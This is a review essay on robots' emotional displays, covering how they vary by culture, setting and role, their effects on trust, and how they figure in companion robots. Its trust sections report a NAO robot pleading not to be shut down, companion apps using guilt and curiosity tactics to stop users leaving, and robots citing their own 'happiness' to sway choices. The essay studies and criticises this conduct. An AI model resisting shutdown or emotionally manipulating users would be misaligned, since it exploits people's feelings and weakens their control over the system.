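The same display at the same moment can mean different things to different people. Fischer and colleagues had a robot apologize when it told people that their chosen chocolate was unavailable. They had noticed that Danish shop assistants would simply say they had run out, while German ones would express some sympathy. They predicted that Danes would find the robot's apology unusually formal, because it took more effort than the occasion normally required.

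The 372 people who finished the survey included 196 native speakers of German, 55 of English and 40 of Danish. The prediction held, but the difference between the Danish and English speakers only just reached statistical significance, and each version of the robot had only about 20 Danish speakers. The apology improved ratings of friendliness and politeness overall, and language background made no significant difference to those ratings. Culture seems to have changed how the apology came across without making it unwelcome.

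The result is a problem for robots that match the customer's emotion. A disappointed Dane and a disappointed German may look and sound similar, so a robot that detects only their disappointment would give both the same apology. It would also need information about local customs.

Other evidence suggests that the situation can matter more than culture, at least when people recognise emotions. In two experiments with 93 East Asian and Western participants, the groups differed significantly in recognising only one robotic expression, fear, and a suitable context appeared able to override that difference. Even if both groups can recognise a robot's fear, they may not both want to see it.

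Culture may matter more when a robot touches someone. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) compared judgements of emotional touch across four pairings of Chinese and Belgian culture, two matched and two mismatched, and found that they differed significantly between matched and mismatched pairings. People judged significantly more of the touches appropriate than inappropriate in every pairing except one of the mismatched ones. Using the same smile on robots in both countries is probably less risky than using the same hug.

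The audience's age is also relevant. In a pilot study by Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, 22 children aged 7 to 11 played a cooperative turn-taking game with a humanoid robot that acted happy or sad with its face, its body or both. The children adjusted their behaviour to the emotion they thought the robot had, but they did not adjust more when it used both face and body. If larger studies confirm this, designers could give children a simpler display with the same effect. They would also have more reason to check that the display suits children, because it changes what children do.

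People's own moods matter too. In another experiment, researchers led participants to feel various emotions and then asked them to rank possible responses from a drone. Their preferences depended on whether they felt good or bad, so even one person living alone with one drone will prefer different responses at different times.

### Watching a scene and being in it

Most of these findings are ratings of imagined or filmed scenes. The workshop participants discussed hypothetical drones, the chocolate customers only watched a video, and the people choosing robots for a factory saw only pictures. The greetings and the card game took place face to face, but briefly and in laboratories. People who like a robot's face in a 12-second clip could tire of it after a few weeks.

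In the car experiment, participants in virtual reality raised most of the objections, and people who watched the videos rarely raised any. Some said that pedestrians would not care about the car's emotion or would have no time to look at it. Others thought that emotions made the car "less professional", or that a sad car should not make people feel blamed. Two pointed out that a reaction might gratify anyone taunting the car. The method may explain part of the gap, since the virtual reality participants answered aloud in a laboratory, while the online participants typed their answers for a few dollars. Even so, designers who rely on online ratings should expect more complaints on the street than they see online.

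### One empty battery in three places

No experiment has tested the same drone in a home, on a farm and at a guarded site, so this comparison rests on reasoning. The drone again has 8% of its battery left, and its designer must choose between the battery icon and the tired display.

Whether a display fits can depend on the drone's role, even when the sector, room and battery level stay the same. Suppose a six-year-old is chasing a toy drone around a living room, and it shows a tired face when its battery runs low. The face fits well because the child may not know what a red bar means, but she knows what tired means and can put the drone on its charger. If the same drone were checking on her grandfather after an operation, he might take a tired face to mean that something is wrong with him, or feel obliged to get up and help. A spoken message to his daughter's phone would be better.

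A display that usually fits can also be wrong for the moment. If the child has just fallen over and is crying, a drone that droops beside her seems to be competing for sympathy. It could instead land quietly and show the battery icon until somebody has comforted her.

When the drone is counting apples in an orchard and the nearest person is half a kilometre away, its tired face is harmless but useless, because nobody can see it. The farmer needs a number on a screen and perhaps an estimate of whether the drone can finish the row. During the harvest, pickers on ladders would be able to see the drone, but low, wobbling flight among them could be dangerous. On an open day, with a school party behind a fence, the tired eyelids might be as useful as they were in the living room. The drone does the same agricultural job in all three cases, so whether the display fits depends mainly on the audience.

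If a drone patrolling a guarded yard at night looks exhausted, an intruder learns that it will soon have to leave. A large battery icon on its body would reveal the same thing, so the objection is to showing the battery level at all, whether or not it looks like a feeling. The drone should send this information privately to the control room. A frightened face would be no better than a tired one, since fewer than half of viewers recognised fear on a drone's face in a video, and an intruder who did recognise it might be encouraged. Once the drone is back in its shed with a technician, the tired face does no harm, because the moment and the audience have changed, even though the sector and the drone's role are the same.

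The sector predicts the first answer in each place reasonably well because it is linked to the likely roles and audiences, but it does not explain why the answer is right. In the living room, that depends on how the face will make someone feel; in the orchard, on whether anyone is there to see it; and in the yard, on who learns about the battery.

### Whether a rule by sector is too coarse

A rule such as "expressive in homes, blank on patrol" is too coarse for judging a particular display, and would give the wrong answer for the grandfather and for the technician's shed. But unlike a rule based on the moment, it can be applied by a manufacturer before the drone is sold, so the drone doesn't have to work out whether the child is laughing or crying.

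Some simple arithmetic shows when that advantage matters. Suppose a display does an amount of good, b, when it fits, and an amount of harm, h, when it doesn't. If the chance that it fits is p, displaying the emotion is better on average than staying blank only when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (b + h)

With a toy drone in a living room, a fitting display might do about as much good as a badly chosen one does harm. The drone should then display an emotion whenever it is more than 50% likely to fit. In the guarded yard, a badly chosen display might do 19 times as much harm as a fitting one does good, which raises the threshold to 95%. A drone that correctly judges whether an emotion fits 80% of the time would meet the first threshold but not the second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a designer might sensibly let the toy display emotions when they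 seem likely to fit and keep the patrol drone blank, even if some emotions would occasionally suit the patrol drone.

A machine's role is a better guide than its sector to how much harm a mistake would do. The drone that checks on the grandfather works in a home, but a misleading face there could frighten a sick man or delay a call for help. The manufacturer often knows the role in advance too, so separate rules for toys, patient monitoring and patrols would be nearly as easy to apply as rules by sector, and would sort these cases better. The machine could then make smaller adjustments for the moment and the audience, as far as it can perceive them reliably.

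A rule that sets the display by role is hard to apply when the role changes during the job. If the patrol drone finds a night worker with a broken leg, its role changes to rescue, and the blank face meant for burglars may no longer be appropriate. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the drone should display in that case, and whether it can switch by itself or has to wait for a guard in the control room.

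## Effects on trust and the risk of manipulation

The patrol drone's expression will affect what the injured night worker does next. If it looks kind, he may assume it means well and trust it enough to tell it where he hurts. If it looks calm, he may assume it knows what it is doing and lie still when it tells him to. If it looks frightened, he may assume it needs something from him and use up his strength trying to help it. These assumptions can be wrong even when he recognises the expression correctly, because a drone can look calm while its radio is broken and nobody is on the way.

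### Goodwill, ability and reliance

People can trust a machine's goodwill, believing that it or whoever runs it is on their side, without trusting its ability to do the job properly, and vice versa. A patient might similarly think a doctor is kind but incompetent.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked both kinds of trust as a robot succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. It fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives the average trust ratings out of 100. The average was 65.3 before anyone had worked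 with the robot.

| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The apology restored 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second, although the robot had done nothing in between to show that it would do better. In the brick-fetching task, ratings of its warmth rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. It makes some sense that people liked the robot again without fully trusting its ability. But even the smaller rise is hard to justify, because an apology doesn't show that the robot can fetch bricks.

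The experiment had no version in which the robot failed and then did nothing, so some of the trust might have come back anyway. It also can't separate the effect of the sad face from that of the spoken apology. And the ratings measure only what people report, which may differ from what they do.

*Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on whether people followed pointing gestures from a human hand, a humanlike robot hand and a three-fingered gripper. People used the cues from the first two but not from the gripper, even though all three were equally accurate. How much people said they trusted a hand was not directly related to whether they used its cues. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people saw a robot guide them badly through a building and then overwhelmingly followed it in a simulated emergency.

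Following a robot's instructions in a laboratory isn't always a sign of trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* mentions an experiment in which people did so partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part.

### What expressive robots gain and lose

Most of the evidence that expressions increase trust comes from ratings. *In robot we trust?* (2023) reports two laboratory experiments with a specially designed robot, which combined people's ratings with physiological measures, including eye tracking. Positive expressions made the robot seem more trustworthy than negative ones and attracted more visual attention. Context also mattered. The robot seemed more trustworthy when there was regulatory fit, a match between how someone presents a choice and whether the other person hopes to gain something or avoid a loss. For example, talking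 about prizes suits a person who hopes to win. Neither result shows that people would take the robot's advice, since they might look longer at a smiling robot and still ignore what it recommends.

In medical settings, showing emotion or empathy tends to raise trust ratings. In an experiment by Vallée and others, summarised in the review *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, highly expressive faces increased trust among 30 French healthcare workers. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* found that empathic replies made people trust medical chat agents more, however human the agents looked. But *Putting Robots in Context* reports two online video studies in which empathic behaviour made no difference to trust when people judged a robot in general.

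Few experiments have measured what people do. In one that did, reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and used the same words but stayed still with the others. In one task, each man chose an item to have on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking. The researchers counted how often the men changed their minds to agree with the robot.

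Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical arguments. Its influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, even though it was expressive.

It is less clear whether being expressive made the effects of the robot's errors worse. In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Krueger says that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one". But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that the errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. They say the brain's response did differ. With the expressive robot, activity rose in regions that people use to judge the intentions of others, as if Pepper had been rude rather than faulty. Exploratory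 analyses linked this activity to lower trust and less influence, but only for the expressive robot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot's charm doesn't make up for bad advice, but weaker evidence that charm makes the loss of trust and influence worse. The participants were all young men, and Pepper's errors were bad manners and bad logic, so the results might differ for other people or for physical errors, such as dropping a cup.

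Two other findings suggest that warmth does not reliably increase trust. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* reports that older adults liked a robot that was kind and touched them, but its warmth did not reduce their loss of trust when it made a medication error. Zibetti and colleagues cite a game by Becker and others in which people decided how many coins to entrust to a robot. Players trusted an emotional robot less than a neutral one and cooperated with it less.

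The men in the Pepper experiment could hear at once that the robot was talking nonsense, but a robot's friendly face is more dangerous when nobody notices its mistakes.

### Too much reliance, in numbers

Trust in a machine is calibrated when people's reliance on it matches how reliable it is at the task. In an invented example, a robot in a hardware shop advises customers on which fixing will hold a shelf, and its advice is right 70% of the time. Customers follow 70% of its advice when it has a plain screen, and 90% after the shop gives it a friendly face. The face doesn't change the quality of the advice, so customers now rely on the robot more than its reliability justifies.

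Customers who can't tell good advice from bad follow the same share of each. Without the face, experts who can always tell would follow only the 70 right answers, so the extra 20 answers they follow because of it are all wrong.

| Out of 100 pieces of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't tell, plain screen | 49 | 21 |
| Customers can't tell, friendly face | 63 | 27 |
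| Customers can tell, plain screen | 70 | 0 |
| Customers can tell, friendly face | 70 | 20 |

Real customers are somewhere in between, so the face leads them to follow between 6 and 20 more pieces of wrong advice.

For customers who can't tell, the face may still do some good, depending on how well they choose by themselves. Let q be the chance that a customer who ignores the robot picks the right fixing, and assume that q is the same whether the robot's advice was right or wrong. The number of right choices out of 100 is then

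49 + 30q with the plain screen, and 63 + 10q with the friendly face

The robot's smile helps customers who would choose correctly less than 70% of the time on their own, and harms those who would do better than that. With the smile, a beginner who is right half the time alone goes from 64 right choices in 100 to 68, while a builder who is right 90% of the time alone drops from 76 to 72. The shop's robot smiles equally at both, so the beginner gains only because the robot happens to be right more often than he is.

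The table also shows why the overall rate of reliance can mislead. Customers who follow 70% of the advice match the robot's reliability, yet they could be following 21 wrong answers or none. An emotional display could help them tell which advice to doubt. Suppose the robot looks unsure about 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones, and customers ignore it whenever it looks unsure. They still follow 70% of its advice, but only 10 of those answers are wrong. Naderi and colleagues mention confidence scores as a way to prevent excessive trust, and a hesitant face could serve the same purpose for someone who never looks at a score. The robot would need to estimate fairly well when it is likely to be wrong.

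### A test for manipulation

A shop might give its robot a friendly face just to look welcoming. Emotional manipulation is using a display to steer someone's choice by exploiting their feelings instead of giving them relevant reasons. One way to identify it is to imagine replacing the display with a plain sentence stating only what is true and relevant to the choice, and ask how much that sentence would influence someone who understood it.

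A display informs if it tells people what a plain sentence used in its place would tell them and doesn't push them any further. Drooping eyelids on a drone with 8% of its battery left can do this. A display persuades if it also urges people to do something, but the sentence would give them a good reason to do it and the emotion is in proportion to that reason. It manipulates if people act on a feeling that the sentence would give them little or no reason to have.

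To test whether a drone's emotional display manipulates people, researchers could show the display to one group and make sure that another group reads a sentence stating the battery level. Comparing the display with a battery icon wouldn't be enough, since more people may charge the drone simply because they noticed its eyelids and missed the icon. A design could fail this test by accident, but a designer who learns that it failed and keeps it has less of an excuse.

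A delivery robot stuck at a kerb might look sad and ask a passer-by for help. Its display means that the robot is stuck and somebody's parcel will be late, which is a decent reason to spend ten seconds lifting it. The display is persuasion if the sad face disappears once the robot is free, but manipulation if the robot is not stuck and is made to look sad so that people will gather and read the advertisement on its side.

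*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) discusses two robots that are harder to excuse than the one at the kerb. A cleaning robot asked people to move by calling itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job". The need to clean the floor is a fair reason to step aside, but pity for the robot isn't. This is a mild case, and little is at stake. The other robot, a NAO, tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. Sometimes it told them that its vision system had counted the beans. At other times it told them "it would make me happy if you used my guess", which was significantly more effective. The robot's happiness is irrelevant to the number of beans, so the test classes this as manipulation. A wrong guess about jelly beans hurts nobody, but a bank could use the same appeal in advice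 about savings.

Children may be especially easy to steer in this way. In the game that Zibetti and colleagues studied, each child chose beads for a necklace and showed them to a robot, which looked happy or sad. The children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials when the robot looked sad, and kept it in 117 of 132 when it looked happy. The researchers had set the order of happy and sad trials in advance, so the robot's reactions didn't reflect any taste in beads, though it is reasonable to consider a partner's taste when making a necklace together. Because the robot showed an emotion in every trial, the experiment can't show what the children would have done without one. Some of them may also have thought that swapping the bead was a rule of the game.

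### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot pleads not to be switched off. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with the rest. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and added, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

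Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. People who did switch it off hesitated longer after a plea, averaging 10 seconds compared with 4.7 without one. The longest average hesitation, 14.4 seconds, came when the robot had been businesslike until the plea, although times in that group varied a great deal. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst of fear from such a robot was confusing. The plea had a clearer effect on how many people left the robot on than ten minutes of friendly conversation did, since whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference.

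Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Some gave other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next. The experiment had no version in which the robot calmly asked to stay on, so it can't separate the effect of the robot's display of fear from the effect of the request itself.

Put plainly, the plea would be "If you hold this button down, the robot will shut down." That is no reason to leave the robot on, and its fear was scripted, so the plea fails the test. The plea did little harm, since people lost nothing by leaving the robot on and 30 of the 43 switched it off anyway. But a few seconds of hesitation could matter a lot if a robot arm had trapped someone's hand. People would probably hesitate less then, but designers have no good reason to take that risk.

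A robot that needs 20 seconds to save somebody's work has a good reason to ask for a delay, and it can give that reason without sounding scared. A robot that would really suffer from being switched off would have an even better reason. A plain statement of that reason would mention the suffering, and the plea could pass the test.

### Companions and goodbyes

People often say goodbye to companion apps before closing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps reply. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to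 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never used such tactics.

The replies used six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion sounded hurt or dependent, pressed the user for an answer, hinted that the user would miss something, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it ignored the goodbye.

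To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and people could then leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
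|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, as people wrote back to complain or correct Jessie. Many others replied out of politeness. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about 43% of people replied politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

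The most effective reply contains hardly any emotion. It kept people more than twice as long as the needy reply and made them no more likely to want to quit than the neutral one. A rule against sad or clingy displays would therefore not cover the most effective tactic, which is also the one users are least likely to resent.

Some of this probably carries over to robots. People are polite at goodbyes out of habit, and a machine standing in front of them should make the habit harder to break. In Horstmann's experiment, some people gave in to a robot's spoken plea. A robot can also follow its owner to the door or hold out its arms, which an app can only describe. But the 37.4% figure applies to those five apps in 2025, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test any robots. The incentive may also differ. A company earns more when people keep using an app that sells advertising or subscriptions,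 or a robot that needs a monthly subscription. It has less reason to prolong a chat if it sells the robot once for a fixed price.

Suppose a companion robot sulks when its owner's subscription ends, turning its back, lowering its head and answering in a small voice. The display is accurate, since the robot sulks only when the payments stop. But the same information in a plain sentence would be only "Your subscription has ended, so the robot will no longer hold conversations or remember your appointments." The owner might renew for the sake of the appointments. The sulking adds guilt about hurting something that is not hurt, so it counts as manipulation under the test even though it correctly signals that the payments have stopped. A message a month earlier with the price and the list of functions would give the owner everything needed to decide.

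### Emotional displays as dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface that exploits people's biases to push them into choices they don't want. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of "confirm-shaming", in which the button for refusing an offer has a label such as "No, I like paying full price." A robot that sulks when someone refuses it does much the same through body language.

Babel and colleagues argue that humanlike design can itself be a dark pattern, even when designers mean no harm and add it only because it seems nice to have. They sort machines into four levels by what the machines claim about themselves. At level 0, a machine claims nothing human. At level 1, it has some humanlike features but is open about being a machine. At level 2, it implies it has its own intentions, and at level 3 it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. They would accept level 3 only in rare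 cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

These levels measure how much a machine pretends, not how strongly it pressures people. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" is at level 3 but doesn't steer anyone's choices. Jessie's "one more thing" claims no feelings, so it would be at about level 2, yet it kept people longest. The levels are more useful for judging whether a display is deceptive. Whether such deception is wrong in itself is a separate dispute. To find manipulation, a designer has to look at the choice the display affects and at who gains from it.

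### Bonds that go one way

The guilt that a sulking robot exploits would probably be stronger in someone who had lived with the robot for years. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012), the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz warned about people's attachment to machines that have no attachment in return. He argued that people become attached to robots, even to vacuum cleaners that do little to invite it, and come to trust them. Empathy and guilt usually stop people from exploiting their friends, but a robot has neither. A company could therefore use owners' bonds with their robots to sell its products to a great many of them at once.

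There is good evidence that people respond to machines with real emotion. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when the company removed its erotic role play. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that social robots prompt real emotional responses and that people tend to return feelings the robot does not have. It also questions whether informed consent solves the problem, because it may be unreasonable to expect people to understand and accept the risks of a relationship that only appears mutual. Stating in the manual that the robot has no feelings may do little for an owner who already knows this and still feels guilty.

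The step about empathy and guilt is weaker, because restraint can also come from the company, its customers or the law. Flourish is presumably no more attached to its users than PolyBuzz is, yet it let every user leave without pressure. This lack of attachment makes exploitation possible, but how a company makes money probably matters more to whether it happens.

Babel and colleagues cite research in which Replika's chatbots used emotional pressure to get users to pay for upgrades and exclusive interactions. Most of the controlled evidence, however, concerns users' time rather than their money, and it doesn't show that manipulation requires a bond. When De Freitas and colleagues compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, "one more thing" worked equally well after both. Fifteen minutes is too short to form much of a relationship, so we can infer little from this about someone who has owned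 a machine for five years. But it suggests that Scheutz's warning is too narrow, since a company can also manipulate people who have only just started using the machine.

### Whether human service work is any different

A defender of emotional robots can reply that people already show emotions they don't feel as part of their jobs. Waiters smile at customers they dislike, and nurses stay cheerful on bad days. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described such work among flight attendants in *The Managed Heart* (1983) and called it emotional labour. If we accept it from people, it seems odd to object to it from robots.

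This reply works for ordinary courtesies. Diners know that a waiter's smile comes with the job, and it still makes the meal more pleasant. The message behind the smile, "You are welcome here, and I am ready to take your order", is true. The robot that apologises because a customer's favourite chocolate has run out is doing much the same, so calling its apology manipulative would mean calling most waiters manipulative too.

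A waiter who tells a diner that he will be terribly lonely if she leaves before dessert is manipulating her, and so is a robot that says the same thing. People often manipulate each other at work, so comparing a robot to a human worker can't excuse the robot's manipulation. A test for manipulation should give the same result for the same words, whether a person or a robot says them.

Even then, a robot could do more harm than the waiter with those words. The waiter may find the line embarrassing and refuse to say it, or stop when he sees that the diner is short of money. He also goes home after his shift, whereas a companion robot can repeat the line every evening to someone who has nobody else to talk to. Companies can also keep refining a robot's lines, which is hard to do with staff. Suppose a company has 200,000 companion robots and tries two farewells on 1,000 owners each. It keeps the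 one that delays owners longer, installs it on every robot overnight, and tests another pair the next week. After a year, the robots could be highly manipulative even if nobody at the company set out to write a manipulative line.

Central control also makes the problem easier to fix. A restaurant chain that wants its staff to stop pleading with diners has to retrain them and hope they comply. The robot company can remove the line from every machine in a day, and an auditor can check its list of farewells instead of observing thousands of waiters.

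## Homes and care

Companion robots depend on emotional displays more than other machines do. A delivery drone can do its job without them. But the U1, a life-sized humanoid that the Chinese company UBTECH launched in June 2026, does not cook, iron or clean, according to humanoid.guide's *UBTech U1 humanoid companion targets seniors and singles*. It holds conversations and moves its head, eyes and mouth, so without its expressions it could do little but talk.

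The case for emotional displays is strongest in homes and care, where the robot's whole purpose is often to provide company or comfort and the display is part of that service. A drone's designer has to show that drooping eyelids signal a low battery better than an icon does, but an icon cannot provide the comfort of a companion robot's nuzzle. Most buyers also know they are paying for a performance, as theatregoers do. However, the buyer is not always the person who lives with the robot. A woman may buy one for her father, who has dementia and may not understand what it is.

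### Companions in 2026

UBTECH (2026) lists daily companionship, emotional support and elder care among the uses of its U1 robot, along with reception work and exhibitions. The company says the robot's lip movements stay within 20 milliseconds of its speech. It also says the robot's language model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but doesn't describe how it tested this. A robot that judged its owner's mood 100 times a day with 90% accuracy would be wrong about ten times a day, and a mistake could lead it to respond cheerfully to news of a death.

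Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) reports prices from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) to 990,000 yuan for the male version of the top model. UBTECH had 13,361 orders by launch day and, according to Li of Reuters, aimed to deliver them all by the end of the year. These orders show that people want such a robot, but not that it makes them less lonely. The marketing also offers much more than a friendly face, with a promise, quoted in Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026), that the robot "will love you unconditionally".

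The makers of the Familiar, a furry robot that should go on sale in 2027, describe a more modest aim. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of Familiar Machines and Magic, says that success means being "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine", and that the company will not profit from the time people spend with the robot. Colin Angle, former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, presented a prototype in May 2026. Banino (2026) explains in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that the Familiar learns the routines and moods of the people it lives with. It might nuzzle someone who is stressed, or walk over to someone who has been staring at a phone for too long and invite them to get up.

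Angle, however, described the next era of robotics as one of machines that "build and sustain human connection". The two aims are compatible if the bond makes owners more willing to follow the robot's suggestion to go outside. The company could check this by counting owners' outings and calls to friends before and after the robot arrives. By Renfrew's standard, the Familiar fails if owners go out less, even if they adore it.

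Japanese companies sell smaller and less human-looking companions. Casio's Moflin apparently becomes more expressive the more its owner strokes or hugs it, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). Since February, Casio has supplied it to a Tokyo hospital to keep children company. Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized robot meerkat, talks frankly to its owner. Mirumi, which clips onto a bag and moves its head in response to sound or touch, is closer to a fashion accessory. It is reasonable to ask for some clinical evidence before giving a robot to children in hospital, though it would be odd to demand it for Mirumi.

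At a conference in Shanghai, someone asked the Yansyn-X2, a humanoid robot that cannot walk, whether it could cry. A few seconds later it looked sad and a single tear appeared in its eye. PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt* explains that software analyses the tone and content of the conversation, motors move a silicone face to match, and a tiny pump releases a drop of liquid at the corner of the eye. Vătu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* that the robot can also cry during an emotional conversation.

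The tears make the robot more lifelike, which PCWPlus reports is its makers' aim, but this doesn't yet give the robot a use. Tears probably make sadness clearer. Yasuhara and Takehara (2026), in *Tears improve the accuracy of conveying sadness in robots*, tested computer-made images of robots with neutral and sad faces, with and without tears, and found that tears helped people recognise sadness. In a home, the harder question is whose sadness the robot is displaying. A tear may seem like sympathy when a widow describes her husband's funeral, but if the robot cries because she wants to go to bed, she has to comfort it.

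### Why exposure is greatest at home

A pedestrian may see a delivery robot for ten seconds, while someone who spends two hours a day with a companion robot will spend 730 hours with it in a year. Even a slight influence from the robot's expressions could add up over that time, though owners may also stop noticing the expressions.

The robot also observes its owner during those hours. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) lists cameras in the U1's eyes, sensors in its chest, and microphones. The robot responds without a wake word, so its microphones presumably stay on. UBTECH says the robot processes data locally where it can, and KrASIA, a business news site, adds that owners can view, export and delete their data. But UBTECH says the robot's slower reasoning uses models with hundreds of billions of parameters. These would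 be hard to run inside a robot, so some private conversations probably reach the company's servers.

How much privacy people lose to a robot's emotional displays depends on what triggers them. A robot has to follow what its owner says and how they look to show sympathy at the right moment, but it needs little more than a touch sensor to purr when someone strokes it. A family that wants a warm, responsive robot for a grandmother therefore does not necessarily need cameras in her bedroom.

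Many of the people these companies hope to reach are also vulnerable. UBTECH plans to donate 100 customised U1 robots in 2026 to support groups including older people living alone and children growing up apart from one or both parents. Yet Global Times reports that only adults may buy or operate the U1. If that age limit is sensible for customers, it is hard to see why it should be relaxed for these children.

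The donated robots will copy the faces and voices of particular people. According to KrASIA, the recipients include families who have lost their only child, so some robots may well copy a dead son or daughter. Parents might find this comforting, or it might make the death harder to accept. The effect may differ between families, and none of the experiments on robot smiles tested anything similar.

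### Evidence of benefit

In *The Effects of Android Robots Displaying Emotion on Humans* (2023), Hille, Bürvenich and colleagues had 12 people talk for about half an hour with an android that looked like a young woman. Eight were over 60, and the other four were professionals who could judge the android's effect on older adults. Hidden researchers wrote its lines and controlled its main expressions (joy, sadness, anger and surprise). The questions moved from favourite seasons to greatest fears.

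Most people remembered only the robot's smile. One professional said it encouraged her to keep talking, partly because it suggested the robot had understood her. Another said the expressions mattered because they came at the right moment. Hille and colleagues conclude that the smile worked as a sign of understanding, and that people probably did not believe the robot was happy.

These interviews are weak evidence of how a product would perform, because people behind the scenes chose when the android smiled. A home robot has to choose for itself, and if it smiles at a story it has not followed, it falsely suggests that it understood. The study also had no android with a still face for comparison, so the interviews show what people liked about the smile but not how much difference it made.

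The participants disagreed about which emotions they wanted from the robot. One could imagine it crying, another wanted compassion, and one insisted it should never be aggressive. Three wanted it to have opinions and argue with them, and one of those thought it would be a problem for people to spend all their time with a companion that always agreed. A Chinese social media user quoted by Global Times similarly complained about people paying a fortune for an endlessly gentle companion while walking away from real relationships at the first sign of friction.

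Animal welfare educators who took part in *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025) wanted animal-like robots to give signals and react badly to some treatment. A robot cat that purrs while a child pulls its tail teaches her that cats like this, and she could get scratched if she tries it on a real one. But a bad reaction might frighten a man with dementia who had only squeezed the robot too hard, so his family should be able to switch such reactions off.

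Researchers at the University of Glasgow studied what makes a robot pet appealing. Their 24 volunteers wore augmented reality headsets that added five kinds of face and five kinds of sound to Qoobo, a soft cushion with a swinging tail. The sounds included cat noises, music and the nonsense speech from the game *Animal Crossing*. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) reports that faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did, and that the volunteers liked anime-style faces as much as animal ones.

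The volunteers said it was very important to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They found human sounds easier to read than animal sounds but liked the animal sounds more. Readability matters less in a companion than in a machine that needs to warn people, because mistaking a robot cat's contentment for curiosity does little harm, whereas misreading a warning can cause an accident. However, the volunteers only tried the designs in a headset, and a voice they found charming there might irritate them after a week or two of living with it.

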